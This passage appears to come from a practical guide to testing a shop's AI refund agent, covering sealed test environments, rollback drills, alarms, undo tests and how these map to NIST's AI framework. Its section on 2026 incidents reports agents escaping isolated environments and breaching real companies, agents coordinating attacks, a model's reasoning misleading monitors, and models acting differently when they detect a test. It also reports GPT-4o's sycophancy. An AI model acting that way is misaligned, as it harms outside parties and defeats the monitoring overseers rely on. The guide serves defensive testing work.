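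The accounts department's agent, which can change payout accounts, would probably fail the first condition. If one successful attack could redirect $500,000, no attack test would justify releasing the agent. The shop would first have to limit the possible loss, for example by having an employee phone the customer before each change takes effect.

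## Keeping the test environment closed off from real systems

Before a release, the team runs 1,000 stored emails through the agent ten times each in a closed copy of the shop's systems. If a developer builds that copy from the live system's settings and forgets to replace the payment service's address, the test would issue real refunds. The shop refunds about $42,000 a week on 1,000 emails, an average of $42 per email, so the test would pay out about $420,000 in a little over eight hours. The $8,000 daily cap might not prevent this, because the test software resets the payment records after every conversation. A thousand customers would also get ten replies each about complaints that staff settled months ago.

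In this example the agent does its job correctly and might even pass the test. An agent that looks for another route when the intended one fails can do more damage, as several AI developers found in 2026.

### Test incidents in 2026

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped an isolated environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), they exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, so the weakness was in the barrier. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* summarises an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Testing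 the agents one at a time could have missed this coordination.

The case led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, Anthropic had asked a Claude model to find hidden data on a fictional company's network and told the model it had no internet access. But the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the tests.

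- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry. The package ran on 15 real systems, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model broke into another company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

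Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, and the breaches came from 6 of them, or about one in 23,500. A few hundred runs without a breach are therefore almost no evidence that an environment is sealed.

In a September follow-up, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. The first search had missed a set of records. A much wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as severe. The same contractor had built all four tests, which had the same fault.

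TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents. Gemini breached three companies in May, and Google took about four months to confirm it. The article doesn't identify the configuration fault in either company's case. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* cites the site's summer reporting of "three breaches, three labs, one vendor" and describes the supply of tests as the main problem.

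In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure, but in September it concluded that its models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. Testers can check directly whether an environment is offline, but nobody yet has a reliable way to check a model for recklessness.

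### Checks before a test starts

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, a consultancy's blog post, warns that a faulty policy file can fail silently, and notes that GitHub released a checking tool in September for this reason. Reading the settings is therefore not enough to rule out misconfigurations, so the team tests the barrier itself.

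1. **Attempt outside connections.** A small program on the test machine, with the same access as the agent's software, tries to reach a public website, the real payment service and the shop's mail server. All these attempts should fail. The tester also runs the program on an ordinary office computer, where the website should open, because a broken program would make any machine look sealed. The refund agent does need one outside connection, since its model runs on the supplier's computers. The three agencies recommend a strict list of permitted destinations and a monitored gateway for such traffic.

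2. **Confirm that the credentials are fakes.** From another computer, the tester presents each credential to the real service with a harmless request, such as one for the account balance. The service should reject it. The tester also searches the test machine for other passwords, for example in old logs. Invented names need the same care, because the fictional company in Anthropic's test had a real namesake. The shop can give its invented customers email addresses on a domain that it owns and doesn't otherwise use.

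3. **Use single-use machines.** The software creates a fresh machine for each run and deletes it afterwards, so nothing an agent leaves behind can affect the next run. To check this, the tester leaves a file on one machine, ends the run and looks for the file in the next. The tester also tries to send a message between two simultaneous runs, which should fail.

4. **Commit a deliberate violation.** At a time the person watching the monitors doesn't know, a script attempts a forbidden connection and requests a $5,000 refund. The tester records whether each attempt raised an alarm and how long it took. At least one monitor should watch the network traffic and not rely on what the agent writes. When Anthropic tried its new after-the-fact monitors on the four-incident record's main cases, they missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded them that the environment was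 simulated.

5. **Time the emergency stop.** Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, suggests withdrawing an agent's access halfway through a set of harmless simulated tasks, while a notification and an account update are still waiting. Someone then checks independently that the waiting actions stopped, the credentials no longer work and any tasks passed to other agents ended too.

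The relevant response time runs from the violation to the agent's last action. Suppose the monitor takes two minutes to raise an alarm, the tester takes five minutes to respond and the stop takes 30 seconds. With 20 conversations at a time, the agent would handle 150 emails in seven and a half minutes and could pay out about $6,300. If the alarm triggered the stop automatically, the agent would handle 50 emails and pay out about $2,100.

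The agent's instructions should also list the systems it may use. None of Anthropic's four prompts did. When researchers replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Such an instruction is easy to add, but it can't replace the barrier between the test environment and real systems.

If an outside tester hosts the environment, the shop should itself run all five checks on the tester's machines. Anthropic and Irregular had different understandings of whether the machines were online, and neither discovered the mismatch until July.

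### Restarting after a stop

The team should stop a test as soon as anything reaches a real system. It should also stop if the monitoring fails, because the team then can't tell whether anything has reached one. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists monitor outages and tampering among the events an organisation's shutdown policy should cover.

Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a brief pause for internal tests and a separate pause for external tests of unreleased models.

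Suppose a test of the refund agent sends one reply to a real customer. Based on National Law Review's summary of the agencies' advice on recovery, the team should restart only when:

- it has found and repaired the fault, and rebuilt the test machines from copies that it knows to be clean;
- the barrier, the monitors, the logs and the emergency stop have all passed their checks again;
- a replay of the same conversation shows that the new controls would have caught the problem;
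- someone with authority over the release has signed a note that records the decision and the remaining risk.

The team should also search every earlier run that used the same settings, since Anthropic's fourth incident predated the three it found first. If an incident happens while a developer is training a model, the recovery must not reinforce the behaviour that caused it or make such behaviour harder to detect.

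### The October 2026 practices

The three agencies published their ten practices on 16 October. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the document the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing closed environments for AI tests. The guidance is voluntary and meant for developers, but most of it also works for a small company.

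| Phase | Practices | What the shop could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. readiness of the organisation and staff | Seal the test copy; name the person who can stop a test |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. checking and securing the monitors | Watch network traffic; commit a deliberate violation |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. shutting down unwanted activity | Save the logs and the machine; cancel the credentials |
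| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume | Repeat the checks and replay the incident |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. notifying government; 10. sharing information publicly | Tell the customer and the model's supplier; meet any legal duty to report |

A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the operator's "explicit or implicit" limits. Implicit limits matter in cases like Anthropic's, where the company never listed the systems that Claude could attack but obviously didn't intend them to include a real company. Near-misses, a separate category, are events that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming control incidents.

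Actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed, so they fall outside the definition of a control incident. Suppose a fault in the enforcing layer lets the refund agent pay a customer $300 without approval. This could be a control incident, but if a thief emailed the agent instructions to request the payment, it could only be a cybersecurity incident. The shop will rarely know which it was in the first hour, so it should stop the agent and save the evidence either way.

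### Affected outsiders and NIST's next steps

TechRadar's article, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues that the practices neglect the people affected by incidents. It counts roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. Those affected included Hugging Face, a security vendor and an Australian government health portal. None was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so none belongs to the document's main audience. The document also excludes prompt injection, a common danger for companies that only use agents. Its monitoring list omits logins and access tokens, which an affected company could check in its own logs.

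Mitiga has a commercial interest in such advice. The document does tell developers to set up channels for outside reports and to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, but it gives those outsiders no procedure of their own, and notification can be slow. According to the article, OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia. Many organisations delete logs after 90 days, so an affected company would have had less than a week to save its evidence.

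NIST may fill part of this gap. Its road map, Internal Report 8621, draws on a workshop in May with more than 400 participants. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST also plans to set up a community of interest on incident management, convene a task group on monitoring and containing agents, and study what AI systems should log. The road map sets no deadlines.

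ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes some of the problems this guidance would have to address. Disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent that also works through other services, and investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because the agent behaves differently each time. Participants also wanted contracts to specify when suppliers must report incidents. The shop could ask its model supplier for this clause now.

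### Realism and recognised tests

A sealed test is safer but less like real use. In the closed copy, the refund agent receives stored delivery reports, so the test won't show what happens when the courier changes its format or its website is down. The team can make the copy more realistic by recording the courier's real responses, including errors and delays, and replaying them. The team should wait until the staged release to test the live connection.

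The agent may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. It might be more careful than usual because its instructions warn of inspections, or less careful because it treats the money as imaginary. Either way, the test result is a poor predictor of how it will behave with customers.

In Anthropic's follow-up, researchers built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and counted how often each model took a severely harmful action. Mythos 5 did so in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might not have done the same on the real internet.

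But what a model writes about its surroundings can be misleading. When researchers edited the record of the original Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it relied too heavily on the models' own statements in July. A tester who discounts every failure in which the agent mentioned a test could therefore dismiss a real problem.

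The shop can measure the effect on its own agent by testing it on two versions of the same 200 emails. One version has obvious signs of a test, such as customers called "Test User 7" and orders for exactly $100. The other has ordinary names, odd amounts and spelling mistakes. Running both versions ten times costs $160. If the agent requests forbidden refunds in 1% of the first set and 4% of the second, the obvious signs make it look safer than it is, and the team should base its release decision on the second set.

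The two rates could also match because the agent detects that both versions are tests, so during the staged release the team compares the rate of forbidden requests on real mail with the rate in the sealed test. A large difference would be a reason to pause the release and read the conversations, although a change in the mail could also cause the difference.

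## Rollback tests for versions and for actions already taken

Suppose the shop releases a new prompt on Monday, and on Wednesday the accounts department notices that the agent has been refunding whole orders when only one item arrived broken. A developer restores the previous release configuration in ten minutes, and it passes its tests. By then, the agent has overpaid 60 customers by a total of $5,400, and each customer has an email confirming their refund amount. The rollback succeeded, but the team still has to reverse the overpayments and correct the emails.

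### What has to return together

Restoring only the prompt creates a combination of parts that nobody has tested, so the team stores each release configuration as one numbered package. Even a complete package can fail, because data and outside services have changed since it was last used.

| Part | What can break when the old version returns |
|---|---|
| Model | The supplier has retired it, so the old prompt has to run on a different model |
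| Prompt | It gives a return period that the shop has since changed |
| Tools | The old software sends amounts in dollars to a payment service that now expects cents |
| Permissions | A limit that the team added later disappears |
| Retrieval data | The old index brings back withdrawn policy pages and emails that the shop has deleted |
| Memory format | The old version can't read the newer version's notes, so it loses track of promises to customers |
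| Conversations in progress | The old version repeats a refund that the newer one has already paid |

The shop has the least control over the model. Once the supplier retires a hosted model, the shop can't bring it back. The team should record the retirement date of the model in its fallback package and test the old prompt on a replacement before then. If no earlier version can run, the team's last resort is to switch off the refund tool and have staff answer the mail, at a cost of about $3,000 a week. The team should rehearse this too, because staff who haven't handled refunds for a year may no longer have working logins.

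The team should keep the current limits during a rollback and test the old version with them in advance. If it restored a package that predates the $8,000 daily cap, the shop would lose the cap while dealing with a fault. The team should also never roll back payment records. If a developer restored Monday's records from a backup, a customer who received $200 on Tuesday could receive it again.

A change to the memory format is safer when it is split across two releases. The first can read both formats but still writes the old one, and the second starts writing the new one. If the second release fails, the team can return to the first and still read all the notes. To test this, the newer version holds 50 conversations in the closed copy, the developer switches back to the earlier version, and the tester continues each conversation with another email. No refund should go out twice, and requests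 that were waiting for approval should still be waiting. The software should also label each note with the release configuration that wrote it. Otherwise, the restored version may read a faulty note, such as "entitled to a refund of the whole order", and repeat the mistake.

In 2012, a mismatch between versions cost Knight Capital, a US brokerage, more than $460 million. When Knight changed the software that sent its orders to the market, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers and no other technician checked, according to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The old code had once stopped sending orders when a customer's order was filled, but Knight had moved that feature and never retested the code. On 1 August, Knight's software sent four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to City AM's *Knight Capital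 fined $12m over trading mistake*.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order in the case describes an attempted rollback that made the losses worse. Knight's staff removed the new code from the servers where it was working correctly, but incoming orders still carried a signal meant for that code. The old code responded to the signal by starting a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier.

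The refund agent could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Each server should report the hash of the configuration it is running, so the team can see if one has missed a change. The team should also test the old version on this week's emails and order data, because a test on data from when that version was in use would not have revealed Knight's problem.

### The rollback drill

The team practises in the closed copy, where software replays recent mail at its usual pace.

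1. **Release a faulty version.** A developer who is not on duty chooses the fault and the time and tells nobody who will be on duty. For example, the agent might ignore the deadline for returns.
2. **Time the response.** The tester records when the faulty version starts, when somebody notices, when somebody decides to roll back and when every server is running the old configuration.
3. **Rerun the release tests.** The tests of the limits and the 40-email test take a few minutes, and the full set of 1,000 emails runs overnight. The restored version's score should match its earlier score on the same emails, within the margin of error. If it scored 97% in June and scores 93% now, some part of the old configuration is probably missing or no longer fits.
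4. **Find and undo the damage.** The team lists everything the faulty version did and undoes what it can. The developer who planted the fault knows how many wrong payments there were, so the tester can check whether the list is complete.

Suppose detection takes 3 hours 10 minutes, the decision takes 45 minutes and restoration takes 20 minutes. At the shop's usual rate of about six emails an hour, the faulty version handles about 25 emails in that time. Restoration accounts for only 8% of the delay, so speeding it up would make little difference. The shop would gain more from a better alarm, or from letting the person on duty roll back without asking anyone. An unnecessary rollback does little harm if recent drills have worked.

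Knight had warnings but didn't act on them. Advisor.ca reports that before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automated emails identifying an error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the SEC's charges included a lack of procedures to guide employees' responses. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case. At the shop, each alarm should go to one named person and include rollback instructions.

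The team should vary the fault between drills. A version that crashes tests only the switch back to the old version, while one that overpays by 10% also tests whether anyone notices the fault. Once a year, the team should run the drill assuming that the old model is no longer available.

### How soon an alarm can catch a faulty version

Some signs of a fault, such as tool errors and requests that the enforcing layer refuses, appear within minutes. The number and average size of refunds take about a day to show a pattern. Customers whom the agent misunderstood may take several days to write again. The quickest signs miss many faults, since a wrong refund of $190 causes no error. Each signal needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, because a version that refuses every customer makes no wrong payments.

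For example, a larger retailer's agent might handle 1,000 requests a day. Normally 0.5% of them fail, or five a day on average, because of a tool error or a refusal by the enforcing layer. A faulty version raises the rate to 1.5%, or 15 a day. The retailer sets its alarm at 12 failures in a day.

If failures are independent, the alarm sounds on about 0.5% of normal days, or roughly twice a year. It sounds on 82% of days with the faulty version, so the chance of catching the fault within two days is about 97%. An alarm at ten failures would catch 93% of faulty days but also sound on about 3% of normal days, or nearly once a month. Staff who investigate that many false alarms may start to ignore the alarm.

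All this assumes that the new version receives all the traffic. In a staged release it receives only part of the traffic, so the alarm threshold has to change with that share. With the thresholds below, false alarms occur on at most about 0.5% of days.

| Share of traffic | Requests a day | Alarm | Sounds on normal days | Sounds on faulty days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 12 failures | 0.5% | 82% |
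| 50% | 500 | 8 failures | 0.4% | 48% |
| 10% | 100 | 4 failures | 0.2% | 6% |

If the faulty version receives 10% of the traffic, the alarm takes about 16 days on average to sound. By then the faulty version has handled about 1,600 requests, compared with about 1,200 if it had received all the traffic. For a subtle fault like this one, a small share delays detection without reducing the total harm. If the team adds up failures over ten days, it can use the 12-failure alarm again and catch the fault 82% of the time, but only after ten days. If the team leaves the daily threshold at 12, the alarm will almost never sound.

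Releasing to a small share of requests is much better at catching severe faults than subtle ones. If the new version fails on 20% of requests, a 10% share is almost certain to trigger the alarm on the first day, after about 20 failures instead of the 200 expected with a full release. It therefore makes sense to start small to catch severe faults, then widen the release fairly quickly to find subtle ones.

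The refund agent handles only 1,000 emails a week, so a 10% share would take ten weeks to produce as much evidence as the retailer gets in a day. The shop can get it sooner from a shadow run, in which the new version processes a copy of every email for a week and the software records its actions without carrying them out. This costs $40 in model fees and lets the team compare the old and new versions on the same emails. A shadow run can't show how customers react to the new version's replies, so the shop still needs the staged release.

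In a staged release, the team should compare the new version with the old one over the same hours. If the courier's website goes down, both versions will produce more errors, and rolling back will not help.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

An alarm can also fail because the team measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

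OpenAI's stored tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went by the users' reaction. That was a poor check, because people may approve of a model that agrees with them, just as the refund agent would probably get higher satisfaction ratings if it overpaid everyone. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined.

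OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It monitored the update over the weekend and concluded on Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it started a full rollback. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. As in the shop's drill, detecting the problem took longer than restoring the earlier version.

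The prompt change is worth copying because it reduced the harm while the slower work continued. The shop could do the same by switching off automatic refunds first and then restoring the old version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The rollback gave them a better model, but it could not undo actions anyone had already taken on the withdrawn model's advice.

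### Which of the agent's actions can be undone

An action is reversible if the team can restore the previous state exactly. It is compensable if a further action can produce an acceptable result at a limited cost, and irreversible if neither is possible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: the system has a full record of the previous state, whoever is undoing the action can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

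A completed refund fails the last two conditions, because the customer has the money and the shop can't take it back on its own. But an action's class depends on timing, since the same refund is reversible while it waits in the payment service's evening batch.

| Action | Before anything leaves the shop or anyone acts on it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read an email, look up an order | Nothing to undo | Nothing to undo |
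| Write a note to memory | Reversible: delete the note | Compensable: also correct any decisions based on it |
| Pass a case to staff | Reversible: withdraw the case | Compensable: review what staff approved |
| Issue a refund | Reversible: cancel the payment | Compensable: ask for the money back or accept the loss |
| Send a reply | Reversible: delete the waiting email | Compensable if a correction is enough; irreversible if it revealed another customer's address |

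Wrongful refusals also have to be corrected. The shop's first agent turned away 280 customers who were owed money, and replacing the agent did not compensate them. To do that, staff had to find every refusal in the log and write to the affected customers. This is only possible if the log records which release configuration was in use for each decision.

A general label for a tool is a poor substitute for this analysis. Waghmare and Sufi gave draft labels to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, using five classes that range from "no effect" to "irreversible". When Sufi later rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system, the ratings matched the draft labels in 75 cases and were stricter in 67. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions, such as whether an outsider might see the change. The labels also often differed from the hints the tools' makers supply.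 A team that relied on those hints would have let the agent use 20 of the tools without an approval that the labels required.

Whether an undo works can also depend on the setting. In the same study, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text typed into a simple form in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. The browsers ran under somewhat different conditions, so this is not a fair comparison between them, but it still gives the shop good reason to test each undo on its own systems.

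### Testing an undo

The tester records the state of the test copy before the action, including payments, orders, memory, waiting emails and cases for staff. The agent then acts, the software undoes the action, and the tester compares the new state with the record. The log should have new entries, and any other difference needs an explanation. The tester then repeats the test under more difficult conditions.

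| Test | What happens | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain undo | The software cancels a waiting refund | Everything but the log is as before |
| Partial failure | The connection drops after the payment service cancels the refund but before the order database records it | The next attempt completes only the missing step |
| Repeated undo | The software runs the same undo twice | The second run changes nothing |
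| Later change by someone else | A staff member adds another refund before the undo | The staff member's refund remains |
| Late undo | The payment has already left | The software reports that it can't cancel the refund and opens a case for staff |

The later change is the easiest to get wrong, because an undo that fully restores the original state can also erase that change. Suppose the agent wrongly records a refund of $190 on an order, and a staff member then correctly refunds $20 for postage, bringing the recorded total to $210. If the undo restores the record saved before the agent acted, the total goes back to $0 and the $20 refund is lost, so the agent could refund the postage again. The undo should subtract the agent's $190 and leave $20.

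Waghmare and Sufi tested this problem with text files. An agent edited a file, a second writer changed it, and the software then tried to remove the agent's edit. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the second writer's work in all eight cases. A method that merged the two sets of changes removed only the agent's edit in the four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, where the edits were on the same line, it left the file for a person to resolve.

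They found similar failures in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, where an undo command meant for the agent's change instead removed a colleague's later change from the history. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start, so a tester who compared only those two states would have passed the undo. The test therefore needs to check both that the mistake is gone and that everyone else's later work is still there.

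These were small tests on invented data, with changes made one after another. They show how an undo can fail but not how often. The study did not cover changes made at the same moment, so the shop should also test those, for instance by having a staff member approve a refund while the undo is running.

### Research on undo for agents

Most systems for undoing an agent's actions borrow from sagas, a database technique from 1987. A saga breaks a long job into steps and pairs each step with another that compensates for it. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but can't book a car, so it has to cancel the hotel and the flight. A saga works best if any step that can't be undone comes last. The refund agent should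 therefore confirm the payment before it emails the customer.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) described an early design that could let a language model decide how to undo each action. The model proposes an action and a matching undo, and the software tries both on a copy. For files, it compares the contents before and after. For databases, where a full copy would take a lot of resources, the model writes a minimal version for the test. Developers can instead supply tested pairs of actions and undos, or use a database's own ability to hold back changes until someone confirms them. Where no undo exists, the design limits the agent's access.

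GoEX also argued that people can often judge an action's result more easily than the proposed code, so they should check afterwards and undo what they don't want. Patil and colleagues reported no measured results. They accepted that a model-written undo might be wrong once, after which the software would remember the failure. One wrong undo may be tolerable for a chat message, but not for a $1,000 refund. The model may also write an unrealistic test database, so the undo can pass the test but fail on real data.

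Later systems differ in how much they leave to the model. According to Perera and colleagues, SagaLLM, from 2025, has a language model write the plan, the code and the compensating steps in advance. Their own system, RAC, logs each tool call as it happens. If a call fails, the software retries it, looks for an alternative and, if neither works, undoes the logged actions in reverse order. It gets the undo step for each action from the tool's description or from the developer, and uses a model only if neither supplies one.

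Perera and colleagues report that RAC was at least 1.5 to 8 times better than recovery led by a language model, in both time and text processed, on complex customer-service and planning problems. This is good evidence that fixed code can make recovery faster and reduce the text processed, but these measures reveal little about whether the undo was complete. RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find an undo for that tool. For the refund agent, that would mean treating a sent email as if it had changed nothing. The shop can test for this by removing the undo for one tool and checking whether the software reports a failure.

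Another group of systems restores the agent as well as its surroundings. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's context (the information it has gathered) from the changes it has made to the outside world. Restoring only one can cause new mistakes. If the shop restores the agent's context to a point before it paid a refund but doesn't cancel the payment, the agent may pay again. If the shop cancels the payment but doesn't restore the context, the agent may tell the customer that the money is on its way. The tester should try both cases.

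*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together and keeps a memory of the failed attempt so that the agent can try something else. *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, which has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of actions and reverses them if a severity measure worsens. Such systems are most useful when the agent works on files and servers that its owner controls, since they can't recall an email the agent has sent.

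### Delay and approval where no undo exists

A development team can delay an action that can't be undone. *Cordon* (Chen and Dong, 2026) describes software that makes reversible changes in a separate copy and puts outward-facing actions, such as emails, in an outbox. Nothing leaves until the software has checked the whole task.

The shop could hold every refund and its confirmation email for a day. It pays out about $6,000 a day, so about $1,060 would normally go out during the 4 hours 15 minutes of the drill. With the hold, the team could cancel all the wrong payments in time. In the case at the start, where nobody noticed the fault for two days, a one-day hold would have saved roughly half of the $5,400. However, honest customers would wait a day longer for their money, and the hold only helps if somebody checks the agent's work during it. To test the hold, the tester cancels one waiting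 payment and confirms that neither the payment nor its email goes out.

The alternative is to ask a person first. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that an agent should act alone only when its action has no effect or is fully restorable. It should ask before taking a compensable action unless it has a budget approved in advance, and it should never take an irreversible action on its own. Under a strict reading of this policy, the refund agent could not send any email without approval.

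Their own data show how often such rules can interrupt an agent. They applied a similar rule, which asks for approval before any compensable, hard-to-recover or irreversible action, to records of 1,209 agent runs without an attack. It would have asked for approval 1,904 times, and only 119 of the 770 runs in which the agent completed its task would have finished without a pause. These were benchmark tasks with one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a similar rate at the shop would mean nearly 1,600 approval requests a week, and staff would soon stop reading them.

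The shop can be more selective. The $200 limit and the daily cap already act as a pre-approved budget. Standard replies containing only the customer's own order details can go out after the delay. A reply that promises money beyond the recorded refund or contains an address from another order should wait for a person to review it. Code can check for both by comparing the reply with the order record, but it may miss a promise in unusual wording.

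A model can also learn to pause before an action it recognises as hard to undo. In its reply to CAISI's questions about agent security, Anthropic (2026) recommends such pauses before actions such as deleting a production database or emailing a large list of people. It adds that no single mechanism is fully reliable, because the model often can't see what makes an action serious in a particular company. For example, a database called "old_orders" may be the accounts department's only copy.

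A backup would protect such a database only if the agent couldn't delete the backup too. The tester should try to delete the backup with the agent's credential and confirm that the attempt fails, then restore the data to a separate machine and time the restore. Nobody should rely on the agent's report of whether the data can be recovered.

### Rollback in CAISI's request for information

In January 2026, CAISI used NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) to ask how far organisations already use "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" for unwanted actions or sequences of actions. This was part of one of nine questions that CAISI asked respondents to prioritise if they had limited time. CAISI also asked how patching or updating an agent differs from updating ordinary software or an AI system that doesn't act.

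The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) counts more than 80 substantive replies to NIST's request for information. Its first takeaway is to extend the existing regime instead of building a new one. Anthropic's reply answers the neighbouring questions on limiting an agent's environment and on its interactions with outsiders, but does not answer the one about rollback.

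In May, CAISI published its own summary of the replies, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports wide agreement that established cybersecurity practices remain relevant but need adapting for agents. Commenters also wanted government guidance on implementation. For rollback, much of the adapting concerns actions the agent has already taken. Software teams have long practice in restoring old versions, but an agent can pay refunds and write to customers for hours before anyone knows that something needs undoing.

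## Which test answers which NIST expectation

A business partner, auditor or insurer may ask the shop how its tests relate to NIST's guidance. The usual reference is the AI RMF Core, which NIST divides into 72 subcategories. Each is a short, numbered statement, such as Measure 2.7, that describes an outcome the organisation should reach. None covers prompt injection or rollback by name, so matching these tests to the Core means interpreting general wording, and another careful reader could match some differently.

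### Five kinds of test and their subcategories

| Test | Subcategories | Evidence to keep | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data separation | Map 2.3, Measure 2.1 | Dated list of partitions with hashes; results of the duplicate search; log of every use of the sealed set | Neither subcategory requires unseen test data |
| Boundary tests | Map 3.3, Map 3.5, Measure 2.6 | Permission table; responses and payment records for all 900 combinations; approvers' results on planted requests | Nothing requires code outside the model to enforce the limits |
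| Prompt injection | Measure 2.7 | Threat model; every attack with its number of attempts and result; proof that the automatic check works | No required attacker skill, number of attempts or pass mark |
| Rollback and undo | Manage 2.3, Manage 2.4, Manage 4.1 | Timed drill records; test results for the restored version; the system's state before and after each undo | Nothing explicitly requires reversing actions already taken |
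| Repeated runs and stated limits | Measure 2.5, Measure 2.13 | Pass marks signed before the test; numbers of emails and runs; margins of error; comparison of the grader with staff | No minimum number of runs or confidence level |

In Map 2.3, NIST asks the team to identify and document matters of scientific integrity, including experimental design, data selection and construct validation (checking that a test measures what it is supposed to measure). Data separation is relevant to all three because a leaked test partly measures whether the agent has seen the emails before. Measure 2.1 gives weaker support for data separation because it covers only the documentation of test sets, metrics and tools, which a team could complete even if its test set had leaked.

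For boundary tests, Map 3.3 calls for a documented scope of application, which the permission table provides. Map 3.5 asks the organisation to define, assess and document its processes for human oversight. The organisation can assess them by planting wrong requests for a month, but a written approval procedure alone is not an assessment. Under Measure 2.6, the organisation should demonstrate that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance and that the system can fail safely. The tester checks safe failure by switching off the order database and confirming that the enforcing layer refuses every refund.

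A reviewer may take safety to mean preventing physical harm, and a wrong refund injures nobody. NIST's outline for a TEVV standard partly supports this view, since it uses preventing injuries as its example of functional safety and lists security separately. That reviewer can file the boundary tests under Measure 2.7, which covers security, and ask for the same evidence.

Under Measure 2.7, the organisation should evaluate and document the security and resilience of the AI system "as identified in the map function". Since the measure refers to the system, testing the model alone is not enough. The reference to the map function means that the threat model determines how much the team has to test. If the team forgot to list the courier's delivery reports as an entry point, it could leave them untested and still appear to satisfy the subcategory. A reviewer should therefore read the threat model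 before the results.

A single evaluation also goes out of date as attackers adapt. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI security. The shop should record the date of every attack result and keep testing after release.

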